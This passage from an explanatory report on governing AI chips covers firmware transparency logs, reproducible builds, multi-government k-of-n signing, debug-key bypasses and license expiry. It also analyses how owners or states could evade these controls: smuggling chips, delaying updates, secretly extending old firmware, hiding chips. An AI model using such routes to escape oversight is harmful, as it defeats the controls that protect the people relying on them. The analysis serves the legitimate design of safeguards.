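An offline chip can check a log proof that arrives with the firmware. With Sigsum, a log designed for this purpose, the signer contacts the log and collects the proof for the user. The owner's staff could carry the firmware and the proof into an isolated data center on a disk, and the chip would need only the public keys of the maker, the log and the witnesses to check them.

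| Question | Can an offline chip answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the maker sign this image? | Yes |
| Is it in a log that enough witnesses have signed? | Yes |
| Has the operator altered anything since the last update? | Yes, if the chip kept the old tree head and received a consistency proof |
| Is there a newer version? | No |
| Has somebody stolen the witnesses' keys since they signed? | No |
| Is the firmware harmless? | No, and a connected chip can't tell either |

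A chip that can send messages could find out whether its information is current. In one of CoSi's applications, a device submits a random number and checks that the number appears in the next statement the witnesses sign. An attacker can't answer with an old statement, because it doesn't contain that number. An air-gapped chip can't submit the number, so an attacker who controls its supply of updates could keep it on a version with known flaws.

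The owner can compensate for most of this with an ordinary laptop outside the isolated network. Staff can download the log, look for newer versions and compare the hashes in it with the ones their chips report. The ArmoredWitness documentation describes a tool for a more direct check, which extracts the installed firmware from the device, hashes it and looks for it in the log. A similar tool for AI chips would have to read the chip's memory without relying on the firmware it was checking.

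### What the firmware does

A hash shows that an update exists, but not what it does. A Sigsum entry consists of a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature, according to KTH, the Swedish technical university. From the log alone, a state could not tell a kill switch from a fix for a memory bug, or detect that the same image sent to everyone behaves differently in one country.

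Reviewers need the firmware itself, and preferably its source code, the version engineers write and can read. They also need to know that the chip runs firmware compiled from that code. Compiling the same code twice often gives different files, because the compiler may include the time, a folder name or some other detail of the machine. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file.

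ArmoredWitness's manifest lists the exact source code version, compiler version and settings used to build the firmware, along with the hash of the finished firmware. A separate program follows the log, rebuilds each new entry and reports any hash that doesn't match. For an AI chip, a laboratory in each country could do the same, then compare its hash with the one in the log and the one in the chip's attestation report. If all three matched, the reviewers would know that the code they had read was the code used to build the chip's firmware.

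Reviewers could still miss a backdoor in the source code. They would probably notice a list of competitors' workshops like the one in the Newag trains, but a subtle, deliberate flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake. Hof and Carle's system at least helps to assign blame. If the compiled file doesn't match the source, whoever compiled it is responsible. If the source contains the backdoor, the signature identifies the developer who submitted it.

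Makers may not want to publish the source code. AI accelerators are generally proprietary, and Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on such a chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. Encrypted firmware is even harder to verify, because the log may contain only the hash of a file that nobody outside the company can read. The maker would have to publish the unencrypted firmware too, and the chip would have to report the hash of that version after decrypting it.

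Apple promised to publish the binary image of every production release of Private Cloud Compute, including an unencrypted version of its own start-up firmware, but only some of the source code. Researchers have to use the compiled files to work out what the rest does. Apple offers them rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws, SecurityWeek reports. It has not said whether the firmware for NVIDIA's GPUs will be published in a form that outsiders can read.

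Petrie and Aarne would avoid the problem by making only the guarantee processor open source. Rival states could then agree on how it checks the rules, while the accelerator's designer kept its other secrets. But the accelerator's closed firmware could still contain a timer that shuts the accelerator down, so an open guarantee processor helps a treaty partner more than it helps an owner who fears sabotage.

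The lists and policies that firmware acts on also need logging. If a published and carefully reviewed firmware image can halt any chip on a signed list, the list matters more than the image. Davidad's design could involve a new policy every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year. A log could handle that easily, and would take about 20 years to reach 2^20 entries, but no human reviewer could examine each policy before it took effect. Reviewers would instead have to approve the full range of policies that the firmware could accept. If a regulator stops a chip by not renewing its operating license, there is no signed message to log.

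### Does publication help attackers?

Publishing firmware can help attackers, because they can compare a repaired version with the previous one to find the flaw, then exploit it on every chip that has not installed the repair. Smugglers would benefit the most, because they have the hardware, they don't want the update, and a description of a flaw in the license check could show them how to bypass the check.

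Keeping updates secret doesn't stop attackers from finding the flaws they repair. Anyone who receives an update can compare it with the old version, and encryption only makes this harder. A state with good laboratories is the attacker most likely to succeed anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps out independent researchers who might have reported the flaw. Once an honest owner has installed the repair and the chip has raised the minimum firmware version it accepts, attackers can no longer use the published flaw against that chip.

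The maker can also log the hash immediately and publish the firmware later. KTH lists delayed publication of vulnerabilities among the possible uses of Sigsum. Apple allows itself to publish a release up to 90 days after it enters the log, or when a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to install a fix before attackers can study it.

Ninety days is too long for rival states to wait. A 500-hour timer like the one Yuyuantiantan imagined could go off more than two months before outsiders saw the code. Reviewers from each bloc would need to see the firmware before anyone installed it, even if the public had to wait. Some reviewers would probably have links to their countries' intelligence services, which could use any flaw the reviewers found during the wait. The maker could reduce this risk by shortening the review, but the reviewers would then have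 less time to find a backdoor.

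## Can a chip be made to require several states' approval?

A transparency log makes a hostile update visible, but one company can still sign it. A chip could refuse any update that lacks signatures from several governments. Under k-of-n approval, an update is valid only if at least k of n named parties, the approvers, have signed it. Programming a chip to count signatures is easy, but it is harder to stop anyone from changing the list of approvers or getting around the count, and to make sure the approvers know what they are signing.

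### How the chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne provide a short program for this check. It would run on the guarantee processor of a flexHEG device, the separate processor that checks or enforces the agreed rules on an AI chip. The program receives the firmware image, a set of signatures labeled with their signers' names, a list of authorized signers and their public keys, and the number k. It then works through these steps:

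1. It hashes the image.
2. It takes a signature and skips it if the named signer is not on the list.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer.
4. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key from the list. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

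Suppose there are seven approvers, A to G, and k is 5. An update arrives with eight signatures, labeled A, B, B, X, C, D, E and F. X is not on the list, and C's signature belongs to a different file. The program counts A and B, skips the second B and X, rejects C's signature, and counts D, E and F. That makes five, so it accepts the update without C or G.

The program is a sketch and leaves out several checks that a real device would need. It doesn't check the version number, so five signatures on a flawed old release would stay valid forever unless the device also had anti-rollback protection. It also doesn't check for an expiry date, a particular chip model or an entry in a public log. Approvers could put the version, date and model inside the image, where their signatures would cover them, but other code would have to enforce them. The program also identifies signers by name, so a government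 that got one key onto the list under two names would have two votes.

Approvers also cannot take back a signature. If A and B sign an update in January and discover a flaw in February, C, D and E can still add their signatures in June and reach five. Expiry dates on signatures would limit this problem, but the chip would need a trusted clock.

### Separate signatures or a shared key

Approvers could also use a threshold signature scheme, in which each holds a share of a single private key. Any k of them can use their shares to produce an ordinary signature together, which the chip checks with one public key.

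The earlier RSA example, in which N = 3233, the private exponent d = 2753 and the hash 2790 has the signature 65, shows the principle. Suppose one government holds the share 1000 and another holds 1753, which add up to 2753. Each raises the hash to the power of its own share:

2790^1000 mod 3233 = 1904

2790^1753 mod 3233 = 3177

Multiplying the results gives 1904 × 3177 mod 3233 = 65, the same signature as before, and neither government had to reveal its share. This simple version works only if both governments take part. Letting any five of seven governments sign requires a more complicated way of dividing the key.

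The main advantage of a jointly made signature is that existing chips could accept it. Their permanent code checks for one valid signature and cannot detect how many people helped make it. NVIDIA could in principle divide its signing key among seven governments without changing the chips. But the governments could not be sure that NVIDIA had destroyed the original key. On new chips, they could avoid this problem by creating the key shares together, so that nobody ever had the whole key, and giving the factory only the public key.

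A threshold signature also hides who approved an update. The holders could divide the key again so that three shares were enough, and the chip would not detect the change. With separate signatures, anyone can see which governments signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is much harder to prove that a government did not sign something, because that would probably require evidence from every device containing its private key.

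Separate signatures would take up too little space for size to be much of an objection. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that quantum computers could not forge, which are larger than ordinary ones. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for read-only code uses one type that takes up 4,627 bytes, so seven would take up about 32 kilobytes. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, already uses a similar rule. When Syta and colleagues described it, its software accepted a list of the network's relays only if a majority of nine directory servers had signed it. For a new chip with a few approvers, separate signatures look like the better choice.

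### How many approvers can impose or block an update?

Imposing an update takes k approvers. To block one, enough approvers must refuse that fewer than k remain, which takes n − k + 1 refusals. With seven approvers, the numbers are:

| Signatures required (k) | Approvers needed to impose an update | Approvers needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules by itself, which is one vote too few. With seven approvers and k = 5, the formula gives two, but if two approvers refuse, the other five can still pass the update. With k = 7, it gives zero. This is probably a slip and doesn't affect the rest of their argument, but a government that used the formula to negotiate its votes would not get the veto it expected.

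The table also describes attacks on the keys. A thief needs k private keys to approve a hostile update, while a saboteur can stop all updates by destroying n − k + 1 keys. If all seven signatures are required, losing one key blocks every later update, including one that would replace the lost key. Each approver would therefore need a secure backup of its key.

States can have different numbers of votes. Suppose three major powers have three votes each and six smaller states have one each, for a total of 15. If an update needs ten votes, blocking it takes six, so two major powers can block it together but one cannot do so alone. If an update needs 13 votes, blocking it takes only three, so every major power has a veto, and so does any group of three smaller states.

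### Unanimity or a supermajority?

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small number of major states or blocs would all have to sign any new rules for the chips. The factory would put their public keys into the guarantee processor. Because rivals would have to consent, it would be difficult to use the chips for one group's political aims.

Without a veto, a state would risk the others combining against it. They might slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, because of a political dispute or to make a leading developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so they expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, even in a system that formally decides by majority.

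Unanimity gives the most risk-tolerant approver control over how strict the rules can become. If six approvers want compulsory safety tests and the seventh thinks they are unnecessary, the tests will not become compulsory. A larger group is more likely to include such an approver and will probably take longer to agree, even in an emergency. If firmware also expires, one approver could eventually stop the chips by refusing to approve its replacement.

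A supermajority rule would let the other states act against one that was using AI to gain too much power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if none of them knew which one would be outvoted. That seems unlikely for the United States and China, which already know they have the most to lose from restrictions on advanced AI.

Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run entirely by major powers. Aarne and Petrie suggest treating them collectively as one approver. A threshold signature could let the members share one key and set their own voting rules without complicating the chip's list of approvers.

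The chip could also require different numbers of approvals for different updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a settings file within a fixed range. For example, any four of seven approvers might be able to set a training limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, while moving it outside that range would take six. The chip would need to sort updates correctly, so changing the code that does the sorting would need at least the higher threshold. Otherwise, four approvers could replace that code and make every update count as a minor one.

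### Changing the list of approvers

The first chips with governance functions will probably be controlled by only one country, because one country's law will have required the functions. To let others join later, Davidad wants the system to have "a quorum to change the quorum". Petrie and Aarne's design allows this, because an update can change the signers and the number of votes required.

If the United States began as the only approver, a transfer could work like this:

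1. Six other governments each supply a public key.
2. The United States signs an update containing a list of all seven keys and setting k to 5. The chip accepts the update because it satisfies the old rule.
3. The chip raises its minimum firmware version, so that nobody can reinstall the firmware with the one-key list.
4. The chip requires five of the seven signatures for every later update.

However, any five approvers could use the same procedure to sign an update that removed the other two or made the United States the only approver again. A veto over ordinary rules therefore gives a state little protection unless it also covers changes to the list of approvers. Requiring all seven signatures for such changes would protect each member, but the group could then never replace an approver that had lost its key.

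The update also has to reach every chip, since any chip that misses it will still need only the first state's approval. The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, illustrates how slow this can be. Computers called resolvers look up these addresses and can check signatures that lead back to one root key. Replacing that key works much like replacing a list of approvers, because resolvers use the old key to verify the new one.

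According to a presentation on the website of NOG.FI, a group of network operators, the new root key appeared on January 11, 2025, and resolvers using the automatic procedure could trust it from February 10. It was due to start signing on October 11, 2026. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that more than 95% of the resolvers that announced which keys they trusted had adopted the new key after about 500 days. About 3.5% still held a key from 2010 that had been invalid since 2019.

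Chip owners might have less reason to make the transfer than resolver operators had to install the new root key, since the operators' lookups could fail without it. If 5% of a million AI chips missed the transfer, 50,000 would remain under one state's control. Governments could look for these chips by having each chip include its signer list and the value of k in its attestation report.

### Who controls the layer below the list?

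A transfer is only nominal if the first state, or a chip maker it can give orders to, has another way to change the firmware. An update could add a k-of-n check to today's AI chips. Like an added log check, though, it would not stop someone with access to the board from installing an image signed only by the maker. New chips could prevent this if their permanent code counted the signatures.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, already requires both the chip's maker and its owner to sign firmware, and its read-only code checks both signatures. CHIPS Alliance describes the two signatures as having "equal imposition", so either party can block an update (a 2-of-2 rule). Even without this rule, an owner could decline to install an update, but the rule also prevents an intruder or maintenance worker from installing one without the owner's key. A foreign government might hold the owner's key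 for chips in its own data centers, although Caliptra's designers did not propose this.

The owner's protection depends on how the chip maker sets up the device. If the fuses hold a hash of the owner's public key, Caliptra rejects firmware signed with any other owner key. But these fuses are optional, and without the hash Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image itself. An attacker with the maker's signature could then include a different owner key and sign with that. The real owner could discover the change afterwards, because the attestation report identifies the owner key.

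**Debug modes** can bypass both signatures. Engineers use them to investigate faults, and some give an outside operator full access to the chip. On a production chip with Caliptra, the process has four steps:

1. Someone requests one of up to eight levels of access.
2. The chip replies with its identity and a random number.
3. The requester returns these with two signatures, made with different algorithms.
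4. The read-only code checks the public keys against a stored hash, verifies both signatures and unlocks the chip.

One company could hold both debug keys. If that company were American, the United States might be able to unlock its own AI chips and escape the agreed rules while its rivals' chips still enforced them. Caliptra includes the debug state in its measurements, so a rival that received accurate reports from the unlocked chips could detect the change. A treaty would still need to specify who holds the debug keys, or require the factory to disable debugging permanently.

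**Whoever can appoint a new owner** can also undo a transfer. OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust. Its *Ownership Transfer* requires either the chip's creator or its current owner to endorse a new owner's keys. If the approving states were the current owner, the creator could still endorse somebody else, possibly the state that had given up control. Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot*, an industry group's requirements for data-center hardware, instead calls for a complete transfer to be possible, for example by using customer keys to invalidate the supplier's. That is closer to what rival states would want, but the maker could then no longer help them if they lost their keys.

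### Building a processor that rivals can trust

If the guarantee processor counts the signatures, its circuits must also be trustworthy. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with detailed scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect. Users can also arrange the same logic in different ways, so a hidden flaw designed for one arrangement would probably not work in another.

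A subtle flaw may go unnoticed even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, or a new design that rivals develop together. They expect the review to work better for firmware and logic circuits than for tamper-proof enclosures, because the science of physical protection is less developed.

The factory could still make a chip that differs from the published design. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, manufacturing machines might be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorized a change. Each major bloc would have staff on site, and somebody other than the manufacturer would test every processor. The chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities and customers, so an attacker could not easily send a compromised batch to one country. Intelligence agencies would also test the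 process by trying to sabotage it, and would be rewarded if they succeeded. Caliptra's specification covers much less of this, because CHIPS Alliance leaves manufacturing security to the companies that use the specification.

Aarne and Petrie's idea of using two processors from rival blocs could also protect the signature count. The chip would install an update only if both processors accepted it, so either bloc could still stop an update. The circuit that compares the processors' answers would also need protection, and they suggest placing it inside several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. In their example, duplication raises the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%, which they think need not rule out the approach.

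If there are three processors, Petrie and Aarne would let any two outvote the third. No single bloc could then use a dishonest processor to stop an update. But two blocs together could approve an update that the third opposed, so states that insisted on unanimous approval would probably object to majority voting in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using more manufacturers may give a saboteur more opportunities.

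### What the internet's root key ceremonies show

The people who manage the internet's root key have already had to convince the world that they use a powerful signing key honestly. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, explains in *Inside the Room* that the root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the DNS. ICANN usually holds a signing ceremony four times a year.

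According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign, an American company, creates a file of the public keys for the next quarter and sends it to ICANN a month or two before the ceremony. Staff from both organizations attend, along with outside auditors and Trusted Community Representatives, who are independent experts from around the world. One of these representatives writes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the root key is kept in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. If a device detects tampering, it can destroy the key.

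Approvers of chip firmware could copy much of this, including the early preparation, the offline keys and the outside observers. They could also publish recordings, as ICANN does. But the observers don't give other countries a technical veto, because a resolver checks one root key, not who attended the ceremony. The key is also kept at facilities in the United States. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, in April, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records one in El Segundo, California, in August.

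Syta and colleagues proposed adding signatures from willing operators of the internet's more than 1,000 top-level domains, such as .org. This would make misuse of the root key much harder to hide. For AI chips, each approver could sign with its own key at a ceremony in its own territory, and other states could send observers. The chip would check that enough approvers had signed.

### The Bybit theft

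In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its wallet required at least three signers to approve each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, but the thieves did not have to steal the signers' keys.

The attackers first compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to manage approvals. They then altered the web page on which signers reviewed transactions. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which attributes the theft to North Korean operatives, reports that the altered code targeted only certain Bybit wallets. Safe{Wallet}'s other customers therefore had no reason to raise the alarm.

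On February 21, Bybit's staff reviewed what looked like a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one. The page displayed that transfer but sent different data to the device used for signing. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved it without checking the full details on the device. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* found that three valid signatures had authorized replacing the program that controlled the wallet with a malicious one. The thieves could then empty the wallet.

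The transaction that defeated Bybit's approval rule was a software update that replaced the code enforcing the rule. An update to an AI chip's signer list could do the same. Bybit's signature check worked correctly, because three authorized people had signed the data. A fourth or fifth signer using the same web page would probably have approved the transaction too.

Independent checks make it much less likely that every approver will miss a hostile change. Suppose each of five approvers has a 10% chance of missing one. If they check independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five rely on a single report that has a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that they all miss it is still 10%.

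Each approver therefore has to inspect the image independently, without relying on the chip maker's description or a shared signing website. The approver's engineers would review the source code, rebuild the firmware, and calculate the hash on their own equipment. Before signing, an official would compare that hash with the one on the signing device. The device should also show in plain language any change to the signer list or to k, because a 64-character hash is meaningless to someone without a trusted copy to compare it with.

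Some approvers may lack the laboratories or staff for this work. If three small states all rely on an American review, their signatures provide political consent but no additional technical check. Such states could run a joint laboratory or hire reviewers with no connection to the other approvers.

Independent inspection is too slow for Davidad's ten-minute policy updates, but all the approvers could review the firmware and the range of policies it accepts in advance. A smaller number of them could then choose a policy within that range during an emergency. They would still need to read the policy on a device they trusted.

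## What happens when a state will not sign, or an owner will not install?

An update that enough governments have signed still has no effect until an owner installs it. An owner who prefers the old rules can keep the old firmware, because anti-rollback protection doesn't force a chip to update. Governments can force installation by making old firmware expire, but the chips then need newly signed firmware regularly, and a government can stop the chips from working by not signing.

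### When voluntary updates are enough

Suppose version 5 of a chip's firmware can certify how much computation a training run used, and version 6 can also certify which safety tests the model passed. An owner who stays on version 5 doesn't deceive anyone, because the attestation report shows which version the chip is running. A treaty partner can ask for version 6 and draw its own conclusions if the owner refuses. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider voluntary updates sufficient for a chip that only produces verifiable claims.

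Suppose version 6 instead makes the chip refuse any training run above 10^25 operations. An owner planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations will leave version 5 in place. The attestation report would show this, but the chip would still carry out the run. Other states could threaten to retaliate against owners of outdated chips, which Aarne and Petrie think could work in some cases. The threat would do little to deter an owner who has hidden the chips.

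Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a milder form of pressure. Up-to-date chips could be designed not to work with outdated ones, or not to send them the most advanced models. It is unclear whether this would be a strong enough incentive to update. A state that kept a whole cluster on the old firmware might be barely affected, since those chips could still work with each other.

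### Two ways to force an update

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each firmware update sets its own expiry date, for example three months away, after which the chip locks until the owner installs newer firmware. The first releases might last only a month, because engineers would expect to find bugs in them. Later releases could last longer, unless AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

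The other method uses operating licenses, the signed messages that let a chip run for a limited time. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license also include the oldest firmware version it allows. Suppose a chip runs version 5 on a license that ends on June 30. On June 10 the regulator publishes version 6, and from then on every new license requires at least that version. The chip keeps working until June 30. If the owner then loads a new license, the chip checks its firmware version against the required minimum and won't run until the owner installs version 6.

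With an expiry date, the approvers decide in advance when everyone must update. With licenses, the regulator can wait and keep issuing them for version 5 if no new rule is needed. But a license can name a single chip, so the regulator can treat one owner differently from the rest.

Both methods work by withholding something from the chip. A command to stop would be less reliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring license is the only dependable way to turn off a chip remotely.

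### What the chip uses as a clock

An expiry date depends on a trusted clock. A flexHEG device would probably contain a battery anyway, to power the sensors that detect tampering, and the same battery and sensors could protect the clock. The designers would still have to decide what happens when the battery dies. If the chip keeps running, a dishonest owner has a reason to drain the battery, but if it locks, an honest owner loses the chip through an ordinary fault.

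A cycle counter is simpler, but it counts only while the chip is running. An owner could therefore store 10,000 chips with 90 days of use left on each, wait until every other state had adopted stricter rules, and then run the chips for 90 days under the old ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would show that the chips had been idle.

With Petrie's embedded off-switches, each security block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It then needs fresh permission, as in the version of Petrie's firmware design that keeps no record of used licenses. A stored chip therefore can't work when it is first switched back on, and the block needs no calendar clock to ensure this. But a chip left on and idle could still save its allowance for later.

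### Short or long renewal periods

An owner can ignore a new rule until their license needs renewal. A three-month license therefore allows up to three months of delay, which is a long time in an emergency. Shorter licenses make new rules take effect sooner, but they create more work and leave less time to recover if something goes wrong.

The table below assumes a fleet of 100,000 chips whose owners renew every license when half its time remains.

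| License period | Longest delay before a new rule applies | Licenses issued per year | Least time to repair a broken connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 73 million | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 10.4 million | 3.5 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 811,000 | 45 days |

Computers could issue 73 million licenses a year without much trouble. The burden would fall mainly on isolated data centers, whose staff would have to carry in new files every few hours unless the site had a data diode that let data in but not out. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication after a network failure. In an emergency, the licenses could be sent by satellite link or on a disk.

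If several governments must sign each license, a short license period also gives them more opportunities to refuse. They must agree at least four times a year if licenses last 90 days, and every day if licenses last one day.

### How a refusal becomes an off switch

A government that vetoes an update keeps the existing rules in force, but if the installed version is set to expire, the veto eventually stops the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that all flexHEG devices could lock down if negotiations over the next update fail, and that an approver could use that threat to extract excessive concessions from the others.

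The danger is greatest if one approver has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anything, wait for its rivals' chips to lock, and keep using its own.

A chip also cannot distinguish a refusal from an accident. If an earthquake destroys an approver's signing facility, the chip receives no signature, just as if the approver had refused. Petrie notes that losing every copy of the licensing keys would disable the chips permanently. Ansari reviewed proposals that would require several parties to approve a training run and found no prototype. Among other questions, the proposals leave open how to handle a signatory that doesn't respond.

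Aarne and Petrie propose making it easier to extend existing firmware than to replace it. All approvers must sign a new update, but only some must sign an extension of the current one. The number of signatures required for an extension therefore matters a great deal.

### Three blocs and a serious flaw

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign any update, while two of them can extend the current firmware for another 90 days. Every chip runs version 7, which expires on day 90. On day 10, engineers in A discover a flaw that lets an owner exceed the agreed limit on training. They write version 8 to fix it. A and B sign, but C refuses. It may distrust the new code, want a looser limit in return for signing, or already be using the flaw.

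Before day 90, A and B cannot repair even their own chips, because those chips also require C's signature. They can switch off their most important clusters or ask inspectors to watch them. C's owners can exploit the flaw for the remaining 80 days, and so can any owner in A or B who learns how it works.

As day 90 approaches, A and B have to choose whether to sign an extension. If both sign, the flawed firmware can keep running until day 180. If neither signs, every chip locks, including their own. C cannot extend version 7 alone, so it needs a signature from A or B, and it might offer one of them a separate deal to get it.

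A and B could also act more aggressively by signing an extension, loading it onto their own chips and keeping the file from C. C's chips would lock while theirs kept working. Aarne and Petrie recognize that when two of three blocs control extensions, they can make demands of the third. To guard against this, chips could reject any extension that names particular devices or does not appear in full in a public log. C could then copy the extension from the log and use it too.

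**If one signature is enough to extend**, C can keep version 7 running indefinitely. No bloc can shut down another's chips, since each can extend its own. But A and B can no longer threaten a shutdown to make C accept the repair, and expiry no longer forces anyone to update.

**If all three must sign an extension**, C can refuse both the repair and the extension, and every chip locks on day 90. Suppose A has six million chips, B three million and C one million. C's refusal would then stop all ten million, nine million of which belong to the other blocs. A or B could make the same threat, so the outcome would depend on which bloc could endure a shutdown longest, giving an advantage to one with a large stock of ordinary AI chips.

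| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep version 7 running after day 90? | Who can make all the chips lock on day 90? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any bloc | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any bloc |

None of these rules fixes the flaw, because version 8 still lacks C's signature. Extensions of two weeks instead of 90 days might help. A and B could then keep their data centers running while they negotiated, without accepting the flawed firmware for another three months.

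The strictest rule would let AI development continue only while every major party consents. Some people might prefer this rule on the grounds that AI development affects all of humanity. Aarne and Petrie describe this view and think such a veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips used for AI research. Chips that run finished models could keep working under limited rules, so a political dispute would not shut down the services that depend on them.

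### Installing an update late

Even when all the blocs sign, one can gain by delaying installation. Suppose version 8, approved on day 20, lowers the training limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. A and B install it the next day. C waits until day 89, so it can train above the new limit for 68 days while its rivals cannot. Anti-rollback protection makes this worse for A and B, because they can't return to version 7 when they notice C's delay. Without an expiry date, C could delay indefinitely.

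Removing the anti-rollback protection would not solve the problem, because C could then return to version 7 after each attestation check.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the time C can gain, and attestation shows which chips have updated. The blocs could also install the new version in stages. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for voluntary commitments, in which the parties take turns committing part of their hardware. If each bloc updated 10% of its chips per round and C stopped during the fourth round, A and B would have at most 40% of their chips under the new limit. They could keep the rest on version 7 until C resumed or that version expired.

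### Secretly extending the old firmware

The extension rule creates a second way to cheat. C could join the other two blocs in publicly signing version 8, but also secretly sign an extension of version 7 for chips in a hidden data center. C can do this alone if an extension needs only one signature, but needs another bloc's help if it requires two. Those chips cannot detect that version 8 exists, because C controls what they receive.

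Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secrecy harder, but it also makes it easier for a signatory to extract concessions by refusing to sign. With only three blocs, requiring more than one signature lets any two of them shut down the third by withholding theirs.

Remote attestation can show that a chip has installed version 8 and can't return to an earlier version, but only if the chip is available to respond. C could claim that 5,000 chips were lost in transit when it had moved them to the hidden site. Operating licenses would help if C could prove to the other states that it had issued none for the missing chips.

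The most ambitious remedy is to control the device that signs. Each bloc would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor like those on the chips. The processor would number or time-stamp everything it signed, record its signatures, and reject any update or extension that conflicted with one it had already signed.

Suppose C's device gave number 41 to version 7 and number 42 to version 8. If C's officials then asked for an extension of version 7, the device would reject the request because it conflicted with version 8. If they had obtained the extension first, it would have taken number 42, and version 8 would have had number 43 or higher. A and B would notice the gap and ask to see the missing signature. A complete numbered record could also show that C had issued no licenses for its lost chips.

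Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some of them look difficult:

- Version 7 remains valid until day 90 even after the blocs approve version 8 on day 20. The device therefore has to allow this ordinary overlap while refusing to lengthen it.
- Each bloc needs a backup of its key in case the first device fails. But a second device with the same key could issue its own number 42, unless the two always shared a record.
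- The device would be in C's territory, where C's laboratories could try to extract the key. They would have to break into only one device, not thousands of AI chips.

Chips could also reject any extension missing from a log with witnesses in every bloc. C would then have to reveal an extension before using it, even if C had extracted its own key.

### Limits on what future updates can do

The remedies so far try to stop states from evading the rules. Owners and states also need protection from whoever writes the next rules, especially if they cannot refuse those rules. Three kinds of limit could protect them, but each would also block some changes that a treaty might need.

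| Limit | Abuse it prevents | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ruleset | Shutting down all of an owner's computing | Repairs to the baseline; control of dangerous small-scale work |
| Rules about future rules | Specific kinds of abusive rule | Any emergency measure that the earlier rule excludes |
| Rules that can only loosen | New restrictions and reporting duties | Compulsory security fixes; responses to new risks |

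#### A baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset defines the minimum computing that a chip always allows, even after its firmware or license has expired. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could permit any work on a small cluster if the chips could verify the cluster's size and its limited connection to the outside. It could also permit specific tasks that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards in place.

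In the three-bloc case, the chips would fall back to this baseline on day 90 instead of locking. Companies could still run approved models, so C's refusal would do less damage. Aarne and Petrie think a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary and lead some states to give up their veto. Major powers would probably still object to losing their most advanced AI research.

The authorities cannot reliably repair the baseline, since an owner must always be able to return to it. If the baseline's test of cluster size has a bug, an owner can exploit it for as long as the chip lasts. An approved model may also turn out, years later, to be dangerous.

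Even without a bug, a limit on cluster size could become outdated. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. If such methods improve, an owner could spread one large training run across many small clusters that the baseline permits.

Choosing the right level is also difficult. RAND's proposal to leave unlicensed chips 1% of their performance amounts to a simple baseline. It would cripple a company with 1,000 chips, but a government with ten million would still have, in theory, the computing power of 100,000. Petrie and Aarne warn that a high baseline leaves little to govern, while a very low one gives owners almost no protection. Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to be too hard for the first flexHEG devices, though designers might add it later.

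#### Rules about future rules

A chip could reject certain updates even if every approver had signed them. For example, it might reject any policy that set the training limit below 10^25 operations. This would protect owners from limits that were gradually tightened until they stopped ordinary work. The restriction would have to be in a part of the chip that updates can't change, or an update could remove it.

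Chips can easily check a number, but not whether a rule is fair. For example, Aarne and Petrie consider a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states hard to express in precise technical terms. A rule that slowed down all chips with a certain amount of memory would pass a chip's check as neutral, even if almost all of those chips were in one country.

The limits a chip can check may also prove wrong. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^24 operations, the approvers could not lower the limit to stop it, even if they all agreed.

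#### Rules that can only loosen

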